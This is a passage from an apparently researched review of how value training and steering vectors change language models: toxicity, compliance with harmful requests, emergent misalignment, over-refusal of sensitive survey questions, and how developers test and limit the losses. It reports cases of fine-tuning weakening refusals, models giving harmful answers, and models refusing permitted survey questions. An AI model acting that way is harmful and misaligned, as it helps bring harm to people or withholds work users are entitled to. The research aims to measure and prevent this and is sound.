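#### Toxic text

To measure toxicity, Choi and colleagues gave the models 3,000 sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text and sampled ten continuations of each. They counted the openings for which an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic. In a second test, the models continued sentences about groups that often face prejudice, and the researchers used another classifier to count the negative continuations. For comparison, they trained the same model on data unrelated to values.

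| Model | Openings with a toxic continuation | Negative sentences about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.02% | 7.59% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.71% | 16.31% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.93% | 18.49% |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.89% | 15.85% |
| Trained on grammar correction | 5.16% | 11.66% |
| Trained on dialogue summaries | 17.61% | 22.44% |

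The figures of 17.02% and 30.93% are not shares of individual continuations, and would correspond to about 2% and 4% of them if toxic continuations were equally likely after every opening. The rate would still be twice as high after value training. The increase didn't come from toxic training text, since the classifier rated only five of more than 8,000 samples as even potentially toxic. It isn't a general effect of fine-tuning either, because none of the other datasets raised toxicity by more than a percentage point. The very low figures for Alpaca and grammar training may be partly due to short continuations, since these models add only a few words in the paper's examples.

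There is less reason to attribute the second test's results to the values, because every kind of training made the model more negative about groups, and training on dialogue summaries had the largest effect. Prompting also had a clear effect on this test, although it hardly changed toxicity. With Gemma-3 27B, prompting raised the share of negative sentences from 16.8% to 23.8%, while training raised it only to 18.0%.

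#### Harmful instructions

Choi and colleagues also gave the models direct requests for harmful material. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of responses that scored 5.

| Category | Original model | Value-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 4.31 (65%) | 4.10 (56%) |
| Deception | 3.51 (40%) | 3.43 (41%) |
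| Political campaigning | 3.94 (51%) | 3.50 (32%) |

The value-trained models were slightly less harmful than the original model in all three categories by average score. Choi and colleagues chose these categories because they had the strongest links between a value and harmful answers, and each figure for the value-trained models comes from the 11 that put most emphasis on a particular value, so these should have been among the worst cases. The paper's conclusion that value training makes models more harmful than the original holds for toxic continuations but not for these requests.

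The starting model probably explains the difference. Choi and colleagues call it only "vanilla" Llama-2-7B, but it was almost certainly the base model, not the chat version. In one of their examples it continues the text of a request instead of answering it, and it complied fully with 65% of the requests for adult content. The chat version refused 77% of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' harmless questions about offensive texts. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so there is little refusal behavior for value training to weaken. The study shows that value training changes what such a model writes, but not whether it would weaken an assistant's refusals.

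The lower scores may also come from the format of the training data. Several sample responses from value-trained models begin with "Because", as if the model were giving a reason in an argument. A reason for doing something harmful is usually less useful than the requested email or social media post, so the judge would score it lower.

### Which values make a difference

Across the 154 models, Choi and colleagues looked for links between the strength of each value and the share of harmful responses in each category. Models that scored higher on hedonism gave more harmful answers about sex and physical harm, among other subjects. Models that scored higher on power produced more hate speech but gave less help with deception and violence. Those that scored higher on achievement produced less hate speech. Many of these links resemble findings about people, but models that scored higher on universalism,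 the concern for everyone's welfare, gave more help with deception, which Choi and colleagues say is hard to explain.

The study covers ten values and 25 categories of harm, which gives 250 possible links. About a dozen would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance, so a single link is weak evidence unless it also appears in another study.

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, by Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing what happens to an assistant, because five of its eight starting models already had some post-training. The researchers used DPO to train each model on 15 values, which they defined as traits that appear in a response, such as empathy or curiosity. Models refused harmful requests more often after training on empathy, honesty or legality, and less often after training on violence, deception and especially creativity.

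Creativity did more damage than violence, possibly because it had more training data, with 30,779 pairs of responses compared with 637 for violence. So a harmless-sounding value can weaken refusals, and value training can also strengthen them as a side effect.

Fine-tuning data doesn't have to be about values to weaken safety training. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmless examples can do so, and that the choice of examples matters. There appears to be no published measurement of how an assistant's refusals change after training on a population's full distribution of survey answers. SubPOP's base models and Choi and colleagues' starting model would be poorly suited to measuring this.

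### Steering vectors and refusals

A steering vector can change a model's refusals without changing its exam results. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for two traits, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and hallucination (inventing facts). Vectors for these traits work in the same way as vectors for a population's values.

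Tang and colleagues audited a method meant to protect a model from bad training data. The developer fine-tunes the model on data that would teach it an unwanted trait, and adds the trait's vector to the model's activations during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training needs to change the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector before using the model. Tang and colleagues repeated this at strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3. The table shows the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark that each model carried out.

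| Model | Hallucination, strength 0 | Hallucination, strength 3 | Sycophancy, strength 0 | Sycophancy, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

MMLU accuracy never varied by more than 2.1 points across the strengths for any model and trait.

The hallucination vector made all three models much less likely to comply with harmful requests. It changed compliance more than it changed hallucination, which stayed at 70% or higher on the study's measure. But much of the drop in compliance probably reversed damage from the training data, because without a vector, models fine-tuned on the hallucination data carried out far more harmful requests than those fine-tuned on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues measured compliance only after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether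 the steered models ended up safer than the original models.

For sycophancy, even the direction of the change depended on the model and the test. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance on HarmBench was the same before and after training. On a second set of harmful requests, its score fell from 67% to 61%, and on a third, its compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

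All three tests used only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the drop from 72.3% to 4.4% came with a rise in false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. The stable MMLU scores make it unlikely that the model refused everything, but false refusals are most likely on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and exam questions rarely do.

Adding steering vectors while the model is in use carries a similar risk. Li and Kasneci found that steering on traits unrelated to safety can weaken refusals, and that correcting the vector can largely restore them.

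### Population norms and safety faults

A change in what a model refuses isn't always a fault, because populations differ in what they think is acceptable to say or ask. A model that matches a population may therefore need to refuse different requests.

A simulated population should decline to answer a question as often as the real population does. Wightman and colleagues report that 14.9% of European Social Survey respondents did not place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13.2% did not answer when asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. The rate was below 10% for every other values question in the main analysis. At least one language model always refused to answer the first two questions. People and models therefore decline some of the same questions, but most people answer them. If 13% of a population declines to answer and the simulated population always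 does, the model has overstated the refusal rate by 87 percentage points.

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on subjects that developers consider sensitive, such as homosexuality and domestic violence, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions. People in these countries had answered the sensitive questions, so the refusals come from the models' training, not from local reluctance to discuss these subjects. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

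A model that refuses a question may still have a good answer. When a model refused a sensitive question, Zahraei and colleagues read the probabilities it gave to the answer options. These withheld answers were closer to human ones, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.259, compared with 0.320 for the sensitive questions the models did answer. Palestine had both the highest rate of refusals and the best match on sensitive questions. However, there were only 29 sensitive questions, and models refused some subjects more than others, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. On a broader set of 222 questions, the withheld answers were no longer closer to people's average answers.

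A simulation should also give offensive answers as often as the population does. If 20% of a public says it wouldn't want neighbours of another race, a model that never gives this answer overstates the public's tolerance, and one that gives it 40% of the time understates it. Choi and colleagues' toxic continuations can't be checked this way, because nobody asked the European respondents to complete the same sentences. The increase in toxicity is still probably a fault. It is an average over profiles that include people devoted to others' welfare, and a faithful imitation of all of them seems unlikely to be twice as toxic as the original model.

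Deciding what an assistant should refuse by default is harder, because value surveys don't ask about it. Someone who says that abortion is never justified may or may not want an assistant to withhold medical information about it. A developer who wants refusals to follow local norms should ask people directly what the assistant ought to do. Refusing to write gambling advertisements reflects a norm if most people in a country say the assistant shouldn't write them, but it is an unintended side effect if the model refuses only because it learned that gambling is unpopular. Refusals based on a majority's preference also restrict everyone else who uses the assistant, which matters more for medical information than for advertisements.

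A population's survey answers can't justify helping with fraud, violence or child abuse. Choi and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a person's values tends to behave like that person, and people who value pleasure highly may break more rules. But people can hold a value linked to bad conduct without approving of that conduct or wanting an assistant to help with it. If a model becomes more willing to help with serious crimes after steering, the developer should treat this as a fault, whatever the target population.

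Refusing the same questionnaire for some groups but not others is nearly always a fault. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the only possible exception is the group aged 15 to 18, because some of Llama's refusals mentioned that the persona was a minor. A developer could reasonably decide that a model shouldn't answer questions about abortion as a minor. The researcher should then leave that age group out of the target population and say so, because if a model refuses at least once for 60% of the group, the rest are not representative of it.

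## Testing a steered model and limiting the losses

Before seeing any results, a developer should decide which losses matter for the steered model's intended use and how large they may be. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set separate limits for distribution match, accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE), compliance with harmful requests and false refusals of harmless ones.
2. Train the steered model, and train a control on unrelated data in the same format, with the same number of steps, learning rate and adapter size.
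3. Give the original model, the steered model and the control the same questions, under the settings that users will have.
4. For each test, calculate the steered model's loss relative to the original, with a confidence interval.
5. Accept the model only if every interval stays within its limit. If an interval extends past the limit, test on more questions or reject the model.

Setting a separate limit for each test can catch a serious loss that an average score could hide. But each extra limit makes a good model more likely to fail by chance, so the developer should leave out tests that don't matter for the intended use.

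A steered model should meet the minimum for distribution match on a survey that was not used in its training. One reasonable minimum is closing half the gap between a uniform guess and a human resample. Llama-3-70B closed 64% of that gap on the General Social Survey after training on SubPOP.

### What the control adds

Comparing the steered model with the original shows how much it has lost, and adding the control helps explain why. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, a copy trained on correct advice refused 79%, and a copy trained on subtly harmful advice refused 62%. Without the copy trained on correct advice, the whole 25-point drop would seem to come from the harmful content. About 8 points may come from fine-tuning itself, although a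 difference that small was within the noise.

For survey training, the control model could learn to predict draws from a bag of colored marbles. The prompt would state the bag's contents, the lettered options would be colors, and the target would be each color's share. If the control lost as much accuracy on MMLU as the steered model, the opinions would probably not be the cause, and the developer should change the training settings or the answer format.

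Testing one adapter is enough to decide whether to release it. Explaining a loss requires testing several adapters of each kind, because repeating the same training can give a different score. A developer who picks the best of several adapters should test it again on new questions, since part of its lead may be luck.

### Choosing the tests

Multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, software tool use and American bar exam questions, then tested nine other abilities. Most of the losses were in tasks where the model writes its answer, such as code, mathematics and responses to harmful requests. Scores on MMLU and the other multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable.

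Safety tests need harmful requests from several sources, because results on the three sets that Tang and colleagues used sometimes moved in opposite directions. They also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to catch false refusals.

If a model can reason before answering, the developer should test it with reasoning on and off. One of Kaplan's models was trained on data in which 75% of the advice was harmful. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and to 42% with it off. A company that tested this model only with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, would be using a much less safe model than the one it tested.

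Calibration needs to be measured on the final version of the model. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, a measure of how well confidence ranked answers by quality fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

### What a test can detect

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). The standard error is 0.4 percentage points at 65% accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions, and 0.8 at 90% on GSM8K's 1,319 problems. The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error because both scores are uncertain.

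Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question. Two versions of a model usually get most of the same questions right and wrong, and those questions say nothing about which version is better. Let b be the number that only the original gets right and c the number that only the steered model gets right. Then

loss = (b − c) / N, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

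Suppose the steered model scores one point lower on both tests, and the two models' results differ on 10% of MMLU questions and 6% of GSM8K problems.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original is right (b) | 772 | 46 |
| Only the steered model is right (c) | 632 | 33 |
| Standard error of the loss, from the two scores alone | 0.57 points | 1.17 points |
| Standard error of the loss, question by question | 0.27 points | 0.67 points |
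| 90% interval for the loss, question by question | 0.6 to 1.4 points | −0.1 to 2.1 points |

If steering had done no harm, each question on which the models differ would be equally likely to favor either model. A split of 772 to 632 or worse would then happen about once in 10,000 tries, so the loss on MMLU is almost certainly real. For 46 to 33 the chance is about 9%, which is too high to rule out luck.

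Graham and colleagues report that GSM8K accuracy stayed within one point of the original for all their models except one trained on pseudoscience about food safety, which lost 16.2 points. Even with all 1,319 problems, a measured drop of one point could reflect a real loss of two, or of almost three if the researcher compares only the two overall scores.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied the coin-toss test to models compressed to run more cheaply. With about 20,000 questions, the test detected a drop of 0.3 points. Running the same model again switched 1.3% of answers between right and wrong, and changing only the hardware or serving software switched up to 2.8%. Changed answers are therefore evidence of damage only if more of them go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Running the original model twice shows how much variation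 to expect.

The same reasoning gives the number of questions to plan for. If steering does no harm and a share f of results change, a developer who wants an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below a limit L needs about

N = 6.2 × f / L².

With f at 6% and a limit of one point, the test needs about 3,700 questions, nearly three times as many as GSM8K has. With f at 5% and a limit of two points on harmful requests, it needs almost 800 requests. A test using Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

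Sampling several answers to each question also reduces the error. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Translations of the same question add less information than new questions. For a set of mathematics problems that appear in several languages, accounting for the repetition nearly doubled the standard error.

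ECE has no such simple formula, so the developer can estimate its error by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating the difference between the models each time.

### Lower learning rates and fewer steps

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Joshi and colleagues found that a lower rate, often with fewer examples per step, could produce nearly the same gain with much less damage to the model's other abilities. On the tool-use task, one such setting scored 1.0 point lower than the best setting but kept 9.3 points more on the other abilities.

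One recommended approach is to set a limit on the loss, then choose the settings with the largest gain within it. A simple search over learning rates took four training runs per task, compared with 21 for the full search, and found equally good settings in two of the three tasks.

The loss can still be large. On the bar exam questions, the best setting gained 23 points but lost 10 elsewhere, and capping the loss at 3 points reduced the gain to 7. Survey training might resemble either case, but Joshi and colleagues didn't test it. They also leave low-rank adapters to future work.

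The evidence for training for fewer steps is weaker. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that losses tended to grow with longer training. But in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the severe losses at high learning rates began so early that stopping sooner wouldn't have prevented them. It makes sense to lower the learning rate first, then stop training when the match on held-out survey questions no longer improves.

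### Mixing in data and penalizing drift

A developer can mix ordinary instructions and answers into the training data, or penalize the model for moving away from the original model's output probabilities, as preference training does. *RL's Razor* (2025) supports the idea behind the penalty. It found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot.

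Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared both approaches. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful medical advice, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The advice represents whatever a developer wants the model to learn, so a good safeguard keeps the last column high and the other two low. Each row is a single training run.

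| Safeguard | Harmful answers, unrelated questions | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions | Trained behavior, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| 5% ordinary data | 4.4% | 13.3% | 52.0% |
| Penalty on output probabilities | 1.6% | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| Penalty on activations | 20.2% | 11.1% | 51.3% |

The ordinary data left the trained behavior intact but made the model slightly less coherent. The penalty on output probabilities protected the model best but weakened what it learned. In another test, which gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, this penalty prevented the model from learning the new meanings at all. The penalty on activations, similar to the one Mazeika and colleagues used with their simulated citizens' assembly, had almost no effect.

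For survey training, it matters which text the penalty applies to. Suppose the public splits 60/40 between two answers and the original model gives 95/5. If the loss adds λ times a KL divergence from the original model's distribution on the same question, the best probability for the first answer is

(0.60 + λ × 0.95) / (1 + λ).

This is 63% when λ is 0.1 and 78% when λ is 1, so the penalty preserves the opinions that the developer wants to change. Applying the penalty only to ordinary text should reduce the match less, because the survey shares would remain the only target on opinion questions. Kaczér and colleagues applied both penalties to the training data, so their results may understate how well a penalty on other text would work.

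A penalty can instead limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) used this approach to raise accuracy on earlier tasks from 60.9% to 65.9%, but the model learned less or more slowly.

When answers to unrelated prompts are mixed into the training data, it matters which model wrote them. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 responses by Claude that applied a philosophy of impermanence. The training reduced self-interested misbehavior, as intended, but it also lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from about 70% to 48%. Adding about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts brought accuracy back to 69% and kept most of the improvement in behavior. Adding another Claude model's answers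 to the same prompts didn't restore accuracy. Training on Qwen's answers afterward, instead of mixing them in, restored accuracy but undid nearly all of the improvement in behavior.

Much of that damage came from imitating another model's reasoning. Survey training usually involves only an answer letter, so the benefit might be smaller for a survey-trained model. Ideological shifts on other topics can also persist despite ordinary data, so a developer with survey answers on those topics should include them too.

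### Switching the adapter on only for opinion questions

If software turns the adapter on for opinion questions and off for everything else, the original model handles all other requests without any loss. No other safeguard offers this, but it works only if the software sorts requests correctly. Suppose the adapter lowers accuracy by 5 points and the software turns it on for 2% of factual questions by mistake. The average loss is only 0.1 points, but the mistakes will probably cluster on questions such as whether vaccines are safe, where a wrong answer can do harm. If the software misses an opinion question, the answer will reflect the original model's opinions.

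Some requests need both the trained skill and a general one. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem that the model must answer using only lowercase letters. The response fails if the model has lost either skill. A request for a balanced speech about a local tax, with correct figures, is similar. The developer therefore has to test the complete system, including the software that sorts requests.

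The switch also limits how much the default changes, because opinions that come up in a story or a business plan would still be the original model's.

### Two decisions

Suppose a polling team wants simulated answers to new questions, and a company wants its public assistant to express a country's range of opinions by default. Both are considering the same two adapters. Adapter A was trained for a long time on survey data alone. Adapter B was trained at a lower learning rate, with the model's own answers mixed into the data. The figures are invented, and each is the worst value in its confidence interval. On this survey, a uniform guess scores 0.21 and a human resample scores 0.03.

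| Test | Adapter A | Adapter B | Polling team's limit | Company's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance, new survey | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Loss on MMLU | 4.6 points | 0.8 points | None | 1 point |
| Loss on GSM8K | 7.5 points | 1.8 points | None | 2 points |
| Rise in ECE on factual questions | 0.06 | 0.01 | None | 0.02 |
| Rise in compliance with harmful requests | 9 points | 1.5 points | None | 2 points |
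| Rise in false refusals of ordinary requests | 1.4 points | 0.8 points | None | 1 point |
| Survey questions refused, worst group | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | None |

The polling team should choose adapter A, even though it fails the company's limits, because B's simulated answers are too far from the public's. The team's software sends the model only survey questions, so a loss in mathematics harms nobody, and the team can keep other people from using the adapter. It still needs a strict limit on refusals within each group. Before relying on A, the team should also check that it does better than a prompt asking for percentages, and compare it with an ordinary regression wherever the team already has people's answers.

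The company should reject A, even though it matches the public better, because the losses would affect everyone who uses the assistant for other work. B meets all the company's limits and still moves the default opinions toward the public's. Before releasing B, the company should check that users can still ask for other perspectives, and use recognition training if they can't. If B had passed every test except the one for ECE, the company could try a calibration repair and then rerun all the tests.

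The company could also put adapter A behind a switch. That would give better answers to direct opinion questions, but the whole system would have to meet the same limits and pass extra tests on questions that mix opinion and fact. If neither version passes, the company can keep the original default and offer the country's perspectives on request.
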